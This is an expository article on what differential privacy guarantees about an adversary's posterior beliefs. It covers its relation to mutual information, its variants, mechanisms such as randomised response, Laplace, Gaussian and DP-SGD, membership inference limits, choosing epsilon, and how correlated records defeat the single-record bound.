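# What differential privacy guarantees about an adversary's posterior, and how it relates to mutual information

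## Background: beliefs, private algorithms and information

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on algorithms that compute statistics, or train models, from data about people. The algorithm must be randomized, and changing one person's data can change the probabilities of its outputs only by a limited amount. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006 in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. The US Census Bureau later used it to publish the tables of the 2020 census, and companies such as Google and Apple use it to train models. Mutual information, an older quantity from communication theory, measures how much observing one random quantity tells an observer about another on average. Both can describe what a trained model reveals about its training data, but differential privacy limits the worst case, while mutual information measures the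 average.

A curator has a dataset x = (x₁, …, xₙ) with one record for each of n people, runs a learning algorithm on it, and releases the resulting model. The learning algorithm is an example of a mechanism, which is any randomised algorithm M that takes a dataset and releases an output Y = M(x). An adversary sees Y and wants to know something about the records. The adversary knows how M works, including how much noise it adds, and lacks only the dataset and the random draws. Before the release, the adversary has a prior, which assigns a probability to each dataset the curator might have. We write X for the dataset as a random variable with this distribution. After seeing Y, the adversary updates the prior to a posterior.

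The adversary's initial knowledge can vary widely. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) allows for an adversary who reads all the model's parameters and controls some or even all of the training data except the record under attack. An adversary who knows every record but one is called an informed adversary.

### How an output changes a belief

Bayes' rule links prior to posterior, and its form in odds is the convenient one here. For two candidate datasets x and x′ and an observed output y,

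Pr[X = x | Y = y] / Pr[X = x′ | Y = y] = (Pr[X = x] / Pr[X = x′]) × (Pr[M(x) = y] / Pr[M(x′) = y]).

The left side is the posterior odds. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which belong to the adversary. The second is the likelihood ratio, which belongs to the mechanism, and it is the only route by which the output can move the odds. (For continuous outputs, densities take the place of probabilities.)

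The natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the privacy loss. A loss of 0 leaves the odds alone, a loss of 1 multiplies them by e ≈ 2.72, and a loss of 10 multiplies them by about 22,000. Since Y is random, so is the loss, and Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, show that nearly every useful measure of leakage is some summary of its distribution. Its mean, when x is the true dataset, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two output distributions. For distributions P and Q with probabilities p and q, that divergence is

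D(P‖Q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)).

It is never negative, it is zero only when P and Q coincide, and in general D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) differ.

### Which datasets count as neighbours

Differential privacy constrains the likelihood ratio only for neighbouring datasets, those that differ in one record. "Differ" has two meanings in the literature. Under replacement, both datasets have n records, and one record has a different value. This definition suits an adversary who knows that a person is in the data and wants to learn what their record contains. Under add/remove, one dataset contains a record that the other lacks. This suits membership inference, where the adversary wants to learn whether the person is in the data.

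The 2006 paper used replacement, and the later journal version by Dwork and colleagues uses add/remove. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a mechanism with privacy parameter ε under add/remove has parameter at most 2ε under replacement. This explains the rule of thumb in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) that replacement guarantees are typically twice as strong. A replacement guarantee does not in general imply an add/remove guarantee. For example, publishing the exact number of records is perfectly private under replacement, because replacing a record never changes the count, but the count always distinguishes add/remove neighbours.

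Published analyses of private training use both conventions. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) traces two lines of work on the same algorithm, one comparing datasets of equal size and the other comparing datasets with and without a given record. An ε reported without its convention is therefore ambiguous by roughly a factor of two. Its meaning also depends on what counts as a record. If one person contributed fifty training examples, a guarantee for a single example covers much less than that person's data. In *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) ask that any statement of a guarantee specify the protected unit. Below, a record holds everything one person contributed, and neighbouring datasets differ by replacement of one record unless the text specifies add/remove.

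### Three versions of the promise

A mechanism M satisfies pure differential privacy, or ε-DP, if for all neighbouring x and x′ and every set S of outputs

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The definition involves no prior, and its probabilities come only from the mechanism's own randomness. The inequality must hold in both directions because x and x′ can be swapped, so the privacy loss always lies between −ε and ε. A deterministic algorithm can satisfy the definition only by ignoring the data, since otherwise some pair of neighbours would produce different outputs with certainty.

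Approximate differential privacy, or (ε,δ)-DP, adds some slack:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

If the privacy loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ for every pair of neighbours, M satisfies this inequality. The converse fails, so δ is not exactly the probability of a large loss. With ε = 0 the definition reduces to a limit on total variation distance,

TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|,

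which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. A limit of this kind can be nearly worthless as protection. Take a mechanism that picks one of the n records at random and publishes it in full. Its output distributions on neighbouring datasets lie within 1/n of each other in total variation, so it satisfies (0, 1/n)-DP, and it exposes somebody on every run. Dwork and colleagues reject a close relative of this mechanism as a "lottery" and give it as their reason for limiting ratios of probabilities instead of differences. For the same reason practitioners quote ε at a δ far below 1/n.

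The third version limits how the privacy loss spreads out. It uses the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α−1)) · ln E[(p(Y)/q(Y))^(α−1)], with Y drawn from P.

A higher order gives more weight to outputs with a large likelihood ratio. As α falls to 1 the quantity approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and as α grows without limit it approaches the largest possible privacy loss. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, call a mechanism ρ-zero-concentrated differentially private, or ρ-zCDP, if

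D_α(M(x)‖M(x′)) ≤ αρ for all neighbouring x, x′ and every α > 1.

Under this condition the privacy loss has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, so large losses are possible but quickly become rarer as their size increases. The condition is between the other two in strength. Every ε-DP mechanism satisfies ½ε²-zCDP, and every ρ-zCDP mechanism satisfies (ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), δ)-DP for every δ > 0.

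All three survive post-processing, meaning that nobody can weaken the guarantee by computing on the output without going back to the data. If a curator runs several mechanisms on one dataset, each with fresh randomness, their ε values add up, as do their ρ values. If k records change together, a chain of k neighbours connects the two datasets, and a pure guarantee weakens from ε to kε, which is called group privacy. For zCDP, ρ grows to k²ρ. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so switching from add/remove to replacement can double ε and quadruple ρ.

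### Mechanisms that keep it

Randomised response is the oldest example. Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys about embarrassing or illegal conduct. Each person holds a secret bit, reports it truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and otherwise reports the opposite. The probabilities of any given report under the two possible secrets have ratio e^ε or e^−ε, so the mechanism satisfies ε-DP but not for any smaller ε. An analyst who knows the flipping probability can correct for it and estimate how many of the n people hold a 1, with an error that grows like √n/ε.

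A trusted curator who holds the true bits can do better by adding noise once, to the total. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity Δ of the released function f, which is the most f can change between neighbouring inputs. The Laplace mechanism releases f(x) plus noise with density (1/(2λ))·e^(−|z|/λ), where λ = Δ/ε. Shifting this density by Δ changes it by a factor of at most e^(Δ/λ) = e^ε at any point, which gives ε-DP. For a count, the sensitivity is 1 and the noise has standard deviation √2/ε, however many people take part.

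Gaussian noise of variance σ² gives ρ-zCDP with ρ = Δ²/2σ². It gives no pure guarantee for any ε, because far out in the tails the ratio of two shifted normal densities grows without limit. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, quote the exact trade-off for a single number:

δ = Φ̄((ε − ρ)/√(2ρ)) − e^ε · Φ̄((ε + ρ)/√(2ρ)),

where Φ̄(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With σ equal to the sensitivity, ρ is 0.5, and at ε = 1 the formula gives δ ≈ 0.127, although the privacy loss exceeds 1 with probability 0.309. That δ is far too large to be useful. Four times as much noise brings it down to about 3 × 10⁻⁶. At that δ the general conversion from zCDP would certify only ε ≈ 1.29, so some of the apparent weakness of a guarantee can come from the conversion.

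Private deep learning adds Gaussian noise thousands of times during training. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error grows fastest) and moves the parameters the other way. In Abadi and colleagues' version of differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), each example enters the batch independently with probability q. The algorithm clips any example's gradient that is longer than a threshold C, shortening it to length C. It then sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate, and moves the parameters. Clipping limits what one example can contribute, which bounds the sensitivity, so the noise gives each step a privacy guarantee. An accounting method combines these into a guarantee for the whole run. With q = 0.01, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, a general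 composition theorem gives ε ≈ 9.34, while the "moments accountant", which tracks the moments of the privacy loss, gives ε ≈ 1.26 for the same training run under add/remove. The analysis covers an adversary who sees the parameters after every step, so it also covers one who sees only the finished model.

### Measuring information

The privacy loss concerns one pair of datasets, whereas mutual information concerns the adversary's whole prior. Mutual information is defined using entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), which measures how uncertain X is. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin flip has entropy ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, or one bit. A coin that lands heads with probability p has entropy h(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p), called the binary entropy.

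The mutual information between X and Y is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior:

I(X;Y) = Σ Pr[Y = y] · D(P(X | Y = y) ‖ P(X)) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Here H(X | Y) is the average entropy that remains in X once Y is known. Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y and is zero exactly when they are independent. Unlike ε, it is defined only for a given prior. The same mechanism conveys 0 nats to an adversary who already knows the dataset, but may convey many to one who knows nothing about it.

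Conditional mutual information is the information that Y carries about X when a third quantity Z is already known, averaged over Z:

I(X;Y | Z) = Σ Pr[Z = z] · I(X;Y | Z = z).

Mutual information with a released model Y can be measured for the whole dataset or for a single record. Dataset-level mutual information is I(X;Y), where X is the whole dataset. Record-level mutual information is I(Xᵢ;Y | X₋ᵢ), where Xᵢ is the i-th record and X₋ᵢ is all the others. Some definitions of privacy set a limit on the record-level quantity.

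Duchi, in *Lexture Notes on Statistics and Information Theory*, derives two rules that do most of the work in this subject. The data-processing inequality is the counterpart of post-processing. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y),

so no computation on a released model can add information about the data behind it. The chain rule splits the information about a whole dataset into contributions from its records, taken in order:

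I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y | X₁) + … + I(Xₙ;Y | X₁,…,Xₙ₋₁).

The conditioning in the chain rule matters. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let Y be 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Y gives no information about either bit on its own, but it reveals X₂ to someone who knows X₁. The chain rule therefore gives 0 + ln 2 as the total information Y carries about the pair.

### One fair bit at ε = 1

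Suppose the dataset is one person's bit, the adversary thinks 0 and 1 equally likely, and the person answers by randomised response with ε = 1. The answer is true with probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.731. If the adversary sees a 1, the likelihood ratio is e, so the odds that the secret is 1 go from 1:1 to e:1 and the posterior probability becomes 73.1%. If the adversary had started at 1%, multiplying the odds by e would have given a posterior of about 2.7%.

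For the fair bit the prior entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, and after either answer h(0.731) ≈ 0.582 nats remain. The answer therefore carries

I(X;Y) = ln 2 − h(0.731) ≈ 0.111 nats,

about 16% of what there was to learn. This is smaller than the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two output distributions, which is 0.462 nats. The divergence compares the answers of a person who holds a 1 with those of a person who holds a 0, whereas mutual information compares each of them with the even mixture that the adversary expects.

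If the person answers a second time with fresh randomness, composition raises ε to 2. The two answers together carry 0.199 nats, slightly less than twice the 0.111 nats in one answer, because part of the second repeats the first. If instead someone passes the first answer through randomised response again and releases only the result, that result is true with probability 0.607 and the information falls to 0.023 nats, consistent with the data-processing inequality.

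## How far one output can move a belief about one record

Randomised response with ε = 1 moved a belief from 50% to 73.1%. If the adversary already knows every record except the one under attack, no other ε-DP mechanism with ε = 1 can move that belief further, however large the dataset or detailed the output. Conversely, a mechanism that never moves such an adversary's belief beyond the limit must be ε-DP.

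### The bound and its converse

Write x₋ᵢ for the records that an informed adversary knows, and M(a, x₋ᵢ) for the output when the i-th record, the one under attack, has the value a. An output y multiplies the adversary's odds between two values a and b by the likelihood ratio

Pr[M(a, x₋ᵢ) = y] / Pr[M(b, x₋ᵢ) = y].

The two datasets are neighbours, so ε-DP keeps this ratio between e^−ε and e^ε for every output.

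The adversary may care about something coarser than the exact value, such as whether an income exceeds some level. Let A be a set of values and p the prior probability that the record lies in it. Given that the record is in A, the probability of the output y is a weighted average of Pr[M(a, x₋ᵢ) = y] over the values a in A. Given that it is not, the probability is a similar average over the remaining values. No term in either average exceeds e^ε times any term in the other, so the averages also differ by a factor of at most e^ε. The odds that the record is in A start at p/(1−p) and end at no more than e^ε·p/(1−p). As a probability, that is

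posterior ≤ e^ε·p / (1 + (e^ε − 1)p).

At the opposite extreme the output multiplies the odds by e^−ε, which gives

posterior ≥ p / (p + (1 − p)e^ε).

Tightening either limit requires knowing more about the mechanism than its ε. Randomised response reaches one of the limits with every answer, and the Laplace mechanism often does too. Suppose the true count is either 40 or 41, depending on the value of the record. Any noisy count above 41 then multiplies the odds in favour of 41 by exactly e^ε, and if the true count is 41, the noisy count is above 41 half the time.

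For the converse, suppose that the posterior stays within these limits for every informed adversary. Take any neighbouring datasets x and x′, which differ only in that the i-th record is a in one and b in the other. Consider an adversary who knows the other records and gives a and b a probability of ½ each. The prior odds are 1, so the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio. At p = ½ the two limits are 1/(1 + e^ε) and e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which are odds of e^−ε and e^ε. Hence

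Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = y]

for every output y, and adding this up over the outputs in a set S gives the definition of ε-DP. The proof uses only even priors on pairs of values, so a mechanism that passes the test for those passes it for all the rest.

*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) credits the 2006 paper that introduced differential privacy with the first equivalence of this kind. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proves the version for add/remove neighbours. It assumes an adversary who knows the target's record and is unsure only whether the dataset contains it. The formulas are the same, with p as the prior probability of inclusion.

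### Adversaries who know less

Few real adversaries know n − 1 records. Under a product prior, however, an adversary who is uncertain about the other records faces the same limit. For such an adversary the probability of an output, given that the target's record is a, is

Pr[Y = y | Xᵢ = a] = Σ Pr[X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ] · Pr[M(a, x₋ᵢ) = y],

with the sum running over all possible values of the other records. Because the records are independent, the weights Pr[X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ] stay the same when b replaces a. Each of the other factors changes by at most e^ε, so the whole sum does too, and the rest of the proof goes through as before. The converse also carries over, since a product prior may put all its probability on one value for each of the other records, which makes the adversary an informed one. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) states both equivalences, one for informed adversaries and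 one for independent records.

The proof assumes only that the target's record is independent of the other records, which may depend on one another. If the target's record is correlated with the others, the weights change with its value, and the odds can move by more than a factor of e^ε. *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that the limit can therefore fail for an adversary who knows less, even though it holds for one who knows nearly everything.

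When records are independent, an adversary who doesn't know the other records usually learns much less about one record than the bound allows. Suppose 10,000 people each hold a fair bit and the curator publishes the total with Laplace noise at ε = 1. For an adversary who knows none of the bits, the true total has a standard deviation of 50, and flipping one person's bit changes it by 1. A typical output therefore moves the adversary's belief that this bit is 1 from 50% to roughly 50.5% or 49.5%. The odds change by the full factor of e only if the output is above 10,000 or below 0, which practically never happens.

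### Ratio, difference and absolute risk

The table shows both limits for six cases. The last two columns compare the highest possible posterior with the prior, first as a ratio and then as a difference.

| ε | Prior | Lowest posterior | Highest posterior | Ratio | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 1.05 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.37% | 2.7% | 2.7 | 1.7 |
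| 1 | 50% | 26.9% | 73.1% | 1.46 | 23.1 |
| 8 | one in a million | one in 3 billion | 0.3% | 2,972 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 1% | 0.0003% | 96.8% | 96.8 | 95.8 |
| 8 | 50% | 0.03% | 99.97% | 2.0 | 50.0 |

The one-in-a-million prior at ε = 8 is the worst of the six cases when measured by the ratio of posterior to prior, but the mildest when measured by their difference or by the posterior alone. For a prior p, the ratio is at most e^ε/(1 + (e^ε − 1)p). This bound approaches e^ε as p falls to zero, but the ratio can never exceed 1/p because a probability cannot exceed 1. A belief of 50% can therefore at most double, so at that prior even ε = 8 looks harmless when measured as a ratio.

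The difference is largest for priors that are neither tiny nor close to 1. Kazan and colleagues find the maximum by setting the derivative with respect to p to zero. It occurs at p = 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)), where the posterior is exactly 1 − p and the rise is

(e^(ε/2) − 1) / (e^(ε/2) + 1).

The belief can move by at most 2.5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 24.5 at ε = 1 and 96.4 at ε = 8, where it goes from 1.8% to 98.2%. Kazan and colleagues also prove that a mechanism is ε-DP if and only if no prior belief moves by more than this amount. They prove the same equivalence for a ratio that stays between e^−ε and e^ε.

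The absolute posterior reflects what the adversary believed beforehand as well as what the output revealed. It is far higher in the example with ε = 0.1 (52.5%) than in the one with ε = 1 (2.7%), although the output barely changed the belief in the first case and nearly tripled it in the second. A data holder who judged releases by the absolute posterior alone could reject a harmless one because the adversary was already well informed.

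Statisticians disagree about which measure of disclosure risk to use. Kazan and colleagues quote an objection by Joseph Hotz and colleagues, who argue that people care a great deal about a small increase in a risk that is already high, and much less about a large relative increase that leaves the risk low. On that view, limiting the ratio is the wrong protection. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) evaluates three kinds of measure against a common list of requirements: absolute risk, prior-to-posterior comparisons, and comparisons with a world in which the person's data went unused. The choice matters less for pure differential privacy, because its limit on the change in odds determines the limits on the other measures once someone specifies a prior, but it still matters a good deal when an agency has to pick ε.

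### What δ permits

With δ > 0 the theorem fails for individual outputs, but there is still a limit on how often the adversary guesses right. Suppose the adversary finds a and b equally likely, and guesses a when the output falls in some set S and b otherwise. Let t be the probability of S when the record is a, and f its probability when the record is b. The success rate is s = ½(t + 1 − f). Applying (ε,δ)-DP to S and to its complement gives

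t ≤ e^ε·f + δ and 1 − f ≤ e^ε·(1 − t) + δ.

The left sides add up to 2s and the right sides to e^ε(2 − 2s) + 2δ, so

s ≤ (e^ε + δ) / (1 + e^ε).

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the limit is 73.1%, the same as for pure DP to three digits.

Work on membership inference usually reports the advantage, t − f, which equals 2s − 1. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the corresponding limit, (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.46 at ε = 1 and δ = 0. Earlier limits were looser. The proof in *That which we call private* (2019) uses only the first of the two inequalities above and arrives at 1 − e^−ε + δe^−ε, which is 0.63 at the same ε and δ. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) cites a limit of e^ε − 1 for pure DP, which is 1.72 at ε = 1. This limit is uninformative once ε exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because no advantage can exceed 1.

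An attacker can have a high success rate without ever being certain. Under pure DP with ε = 1, the first inequality implies that an attacker who wrongly labels 0.1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 0.27% of members.

With δ > 0 certainty becomes possible. Take a record that is a single bit. With probability δ the curator publishes the bit with a note that it is exact, and otherwise releases a randomised response with parameter ε. Publishing the exact bit adds at most δ to the probability of any set of outputs, and everything else obeys the factor e^ε, so the mechanism is (ε,δ)-DP. An adversary with an even prior who simply believes the published bit is right with probability

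δ + (1 − δ)·e^ε/(1 + e^ε) = (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε).

This equals the limit, so nobody can tighten the formula. Yet an output that carries the note moves any prior, even one in a million, to 100% or 0%. The parameter δ limits how often this happens, but not how far the belief moves when it does. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) draws the same distinction for attacks on models. (ε,δ)-DP limits an attacker's overall accuracy, but not the accuracy of the positive guesses if the attacker makes them only on sufficiently rare outputs.

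If the curator treats each of a million people's bits this way, independently and with δ = 10⁻⁵, the release is still (ε,δ)-DP but exposes ten people on average. Kasiviswanathan and Smith compare the adversary's conclusions with and without a person's data and find that approximate DP gives a meaningful guarantee when δ is below about ε²/n, which is 10⁻⁸ for a million records and ε = 0.1.

For a mechanism whose details are unknown, the remaining question is how often the posterior can leave the range that pure DP would guarantee. Choose some ε′ > ε, write P and Q for the output distributions on two neighbouring datasets, and let B be the set of outputs more than e^ε′ times as likely under P as under Q. Then

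P(B) ≤ e^ε·Q(B) + δ ≤ e^(ε−ε′)·P(B) + δ,

and therefore P(B) ≤ δ/(1 − e^(ε−ε′)). Outputs whose privacy loss is below −ε′ add at most e^−ε′ times as much. Setting the total equal to δ′ and solving for ε′ gives the formula in Kazan and colleagues' paper:

ε′ = ln((δ′e^ε + δ)/(δ′ − δ)).

With probability at least 1 − δ′, the posterior satisfies the pure bound with ε′ in place of ε. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε′ is 1.0001 if a 1% failure rate is acceptable, so δ barely weakens the bound. If the bound may fail only twice in a million runs, ε′ rises to 1.86.

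Probabilistic differential privacy is the intermediate property that the privacy loss lies between −ε and ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Kazan and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to the posterior bound holding with probability at least 1 − δ for every prior, and to the corresponding bound on the ratio. An (ε,δ)-DP guarantee implies it only with the larger ε′ and δ′. Few people use it as a guarantee by itself, because processing the output can break it.

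When δ > 0, bounding the difference between posterior and prior is no longer equivalent to probabilistic DP with the same parameters. If the difference is at most (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1) in either direction with probability 1 − δ for every prior, the mechanism is guaranteed to satisfy probabilistic DP only with 2δ in place of δ, or with a larger ε. The counterexample is a mechanism that usually publishes nothing and occasionally runs randomised response with a slightly larger ε. One of the two answers moves an adversary with a low prior past the bound, and the other does the same to an adversary with a high prior, so each adversary sees fewer failures than occur in total.

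The high-probability bound is useful for repeated releases. Suppose an analyst asks a series of queries, each 0.05-DP, and the adversary starts with a prior of 50%. If the ε values add up, the limit on the posterior passes 80% after 28 queries. Kazan and colleagues show that accepting a 5% chance of failure and using the best possible composition theorem delays this to 96 queries.

They also consider a company that publishes statistics about its subscribers every day, each time under zCDP with ρ = 0.01. For an adversary with a prior of 50%, their upper bound on the posterior, which holds with 99% probability, is 83% after a week and 96% after a month. Part of that increase comes from the conversion to (ε,δ)-DP. With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss after a week is normally distributed with mean 0.07 and variance 0.14 when the subscriber is in the data, so only 1% of outputs would take the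 adversary above about 72%.

### Setting ε from a tolerable posterior

Some data holders have chosen values of ε far above early advice. Kazan and Reiter (2023), in *Prior-itizing Privacy*, report that this advice ranged from 0.01 to ln 3 ≈ 1.1, whereas ε was 8.6 for OnTheMap (a US Census Bureau service that maps where people live and work), 14 for data collection in Apple's iOS 10.1.1, and the equivalent of 17.14 for the 2020 census redistricting data. At ε = 17.14, the theorem allows a prior of one in a million to rise to a posterior of 96.5%. The worst-case bound offers almost no protection at that level, and how far real attacks fall short of it has to be measured.

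Kazan and Reiter propose working backwards from the risk that an agency will accept. Let p be the adversary's prior probability that a person is in the data, and q the probability that the person's record is in some sensitive set if so. They assume pure DP with add/remove neighbours and an adversary who knows the mechanism. They also assume that the adversary's beliefs about the other records do not depend on whether this person took part or on what the person's record contains. The posterior probability that the person is in the data with a sensitive value is then at most

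1 / (pq + e^−2ε·p(1 − q) + e^−ε·(1 − p))

times the prior. The terms of the denominator cover a participant with a sensitive value, a participant with some other value, and a person who is absent. The 2ε is the usual price of a replacement under add/remove neighbours. The agency decides the largest ratio it will tolerate at each p and q, solves for ε, and uses the smallest answer.

In one of the paper's examples, a healthcare provider wants to publish counts of people with a certain cancer. Being in the data is itself the secret, so q = 1. Suppose the provider accepts any posterior up to 10%, and a higher one only if it is at most three times the prior. The most restrictive prior is then one in 30, which gives ε = ln(29/9) ≈ 1.17. A provider that allowed at most a tripling for every p and q would need ε = ½ ln 3 ≈ 0.55. Much of the noise under that uniform rule would therefore guard against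 adversaries whose posteriors would have stayed low anyway.

The method covers only pure DP. Kazan and colleagues extend the idea to approximate DP, but their extension assumes an informed adversary. Suppose an agency publishes monthly statistics about a restricted database. Over a year, it wants no one to become more than 20 percentage points more confident that a given person has access. Setting (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1) equal to 0.2 gives a total ε of 0.81. Under pure DP, if the monthly values of ε are simply added, each month gets 0.068. If the agency accepts a 1% chance that the limit fails and a total δ of 10⁻⁶, each month's ε can be about 0.135, though Kazan and colleagues warn that the two methods rest on different assumptions about the adversary.

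Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, express the tolerance in odds. Their assumptions are those of Kazan and Reiter. They divide the odds that a person's record is sensitive, given that the person is in the data, by the odds given that the person is not. If this odds ratio is w before the release, it is between e^−2ε·w and e^2ε·w afterwards. An agency willing to let it grow by a factor of B(w) therefore needs

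ε ≤ ½ ln B(w) for every w.

A study of Crohn's disease with 1,095 participants illustrates the rule. About half of them had the disease, compared with about 0.125% of the population. Learning that someone took part therefore raises an adversary's belief that the person has the disease from 0.125% to 50%, so w ≈ 800. The hypothetical agency tolerates a fivefold increase at w = 800, which would allow ε = 0.805, but only a doubling at w = 1, which requires ε ≤ 0.347. It must use the smaller value, so an adversary who starts at 50% for a participant ends at no more than 66.7%.

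The prior odds ratio cancels in this rule, so only the smallest tolerance in the agency's profile affects the answer. Every profile whose smallest tolerance is a doubling gives 0.347. In the example, the adversary also learns far more from the fact of participation than from the published results, whatever the choice of ε.

Add/remove neighbours do not suit a dataset whose size is public and fixed. If Alice is not among its m members, somebody else must be. Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, analyse this case with replacement neighbours. Their adversary knows the whole population of n people and m − 1 of the members, and wants to know whether Alice is the last one. If p is the prior probability that she is, and she is in fact in the data, the ratio of posterior to prior lies between

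1/(p + (1 − p)e^ε) and 1/(p + (1 − p)e^−ε).

The limits are the same as before, although Alice's absence now corresponds to an average over n − m datasets, each with a different person in her place, because all these datasets are neighbours of the real one. Under pure DP the limits always hold. Under approximate DP, ε′ replaces ε, and each alternative dataset has its own outputs on which the privacy loss is too large. In general, the probability that the limits fail is therefore bounded only by (n − m)δ′. For a sample of a thousand from a population of a million, this bound is useless unless δ′ is well below 10⁻⁶.

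For Gaussian noise, Sørensen and colleagues derive a sharper limit and test it by simulation. With 90 members drawn from a population of 100, failures were about a hundred times rarer than even the sharper limit allowed. The adversary averages over many alternative datasets in this case, so one with an extreme likelihood ratio has little effect. The gap between the failure rate and the limit closed at 99 members, when only one alternative remained. The simulations used δ of about 0.08 or more, because failures at smaller values were too rare to simulate, so it remains unclear what happens at realistic settings.

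Noise can also be calibrated directly to an attack's success, without first choosing ε. *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy with Applications to Noise Calibration* (Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) derives tight limits for a single measure that covers membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction of whole records. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) shows that direct calibration can reach the same risk with less noise than calibration through an (ε,δ) pair. However, if the noise is chosen by the attacker's advantage alone, the reduction can help an attacker who accuses very few people and is nearly always right about them, so the paper recommends fixing the tolerated false positive and false negative rates instead. For mechanisms that can fail catastrophically, it advises keeping the usual (ε,δ) calibration.

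A single (ε,δ) pair can also mislead someone comparing two releases. For example, the privacy blog *Ted is writing things* notes that a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ is less private than one with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹, despite its smaller ε. The blog recommends reporting Gaussian differential privacy, which summarises a mechanism's whole trade-off between false positives and false negatives in one number by comparing it with that of a Gaussian mechanism.

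## Why the promise cannot hold for every prior

The limits on the posterior hold if the adversary knows every other record, or if their prior makes the target's record independent of the others. An adversary who meets neither condition starts with less knowledge but can learn far more, because other people's records also carry information about the target.

### A thousand identical bits

Suppose 1,000 households share a water supply, and each holds a bit recording whether its water was contaminated. The adversary knows that the bits are all equal and thinks 0 and 1 equally likely. The curator publishes the mean with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. Changing one of the n = 1,000 bits changes the mean by 1/n, so the noise has scale 1/(nε) = 0.01. The true mean is either 0 or 1, so the adversary can infer everyone's bit by guessing 1 when the output is above ½ and 0 otherwise, with an error probability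 of ½e^−50, or about 10⁻²².

An informed adversary, who knows the other 999 bits, learns nothing from the same output because those bits already determine the last one. The mutual information I(Xᵢ;Y) is almost exactly ln 2 nats, or one bit, which is the most any output could reveal about household i. The conditional mutual information I(Xᵢ;Y | X₋ᵢ) is zero. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (Cuff and Yu, 2016) points out that a bound on the conditional quantity does not bound the unconditional one when records are correlated.

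The mechanism is still 0.1-DP, but the adversary is choosing between two datasets that differ in 1,000 records, so the relevant guarantee is group privacy with kε = 100. Any output of 1 or more multiplies the odds in favour of contamination by e^100, exactly the group limit. The limit is still useful for small groups. If a person's record is correlated with those of three relatives and independent of everyone else's, the odds can change by a factor of at most e^(4ε). At ε = 0.1, that raises a 50% belief to at most 59.9%, compared with 52.5% for an independent record.

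Much weaker correlation is enough to break the single-record limit. Suppose a drug cures either 40% or 60% of patients, the adversary finds these equally likely, and the 1,000 bits record who recovered in a trial. The noisy mean will typically be within about 0.02 of the true cure rate, so the adversary learns which rate is right, which is what the trial was meant to find out. The adversary's belief that a given patient recovered then goes from 50% to roughly 40% or 60%, a change of about 10 percentage points where the limit allows 2.5. The belief changes just as much for a patient who took the drug outside the trial.

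### What no useful mechanism can promise

A different mechanism would not help. Suppose some mechanism kept the odds between any two values of any record within a factor of e^ε of their prior value, whatever the prior. Take any two different datasets x and x′, and pick a person whose record is a in x and b in x′. Now consider an adversary who gives each dataset a probability of ½. For this adversary, knowing the person's record is the same as knowing the dataset, so the odds between a and b are the odds between x and x′. The promise therefore requires

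Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = y]

for every output and every pair of datasets, however many records they differ in. At ε = 0.1, nobody could distinguish a dataset of all zeros from one of all ones with a success rate above 52.5%. Such a mechanism cannot publish a usable count of anything.

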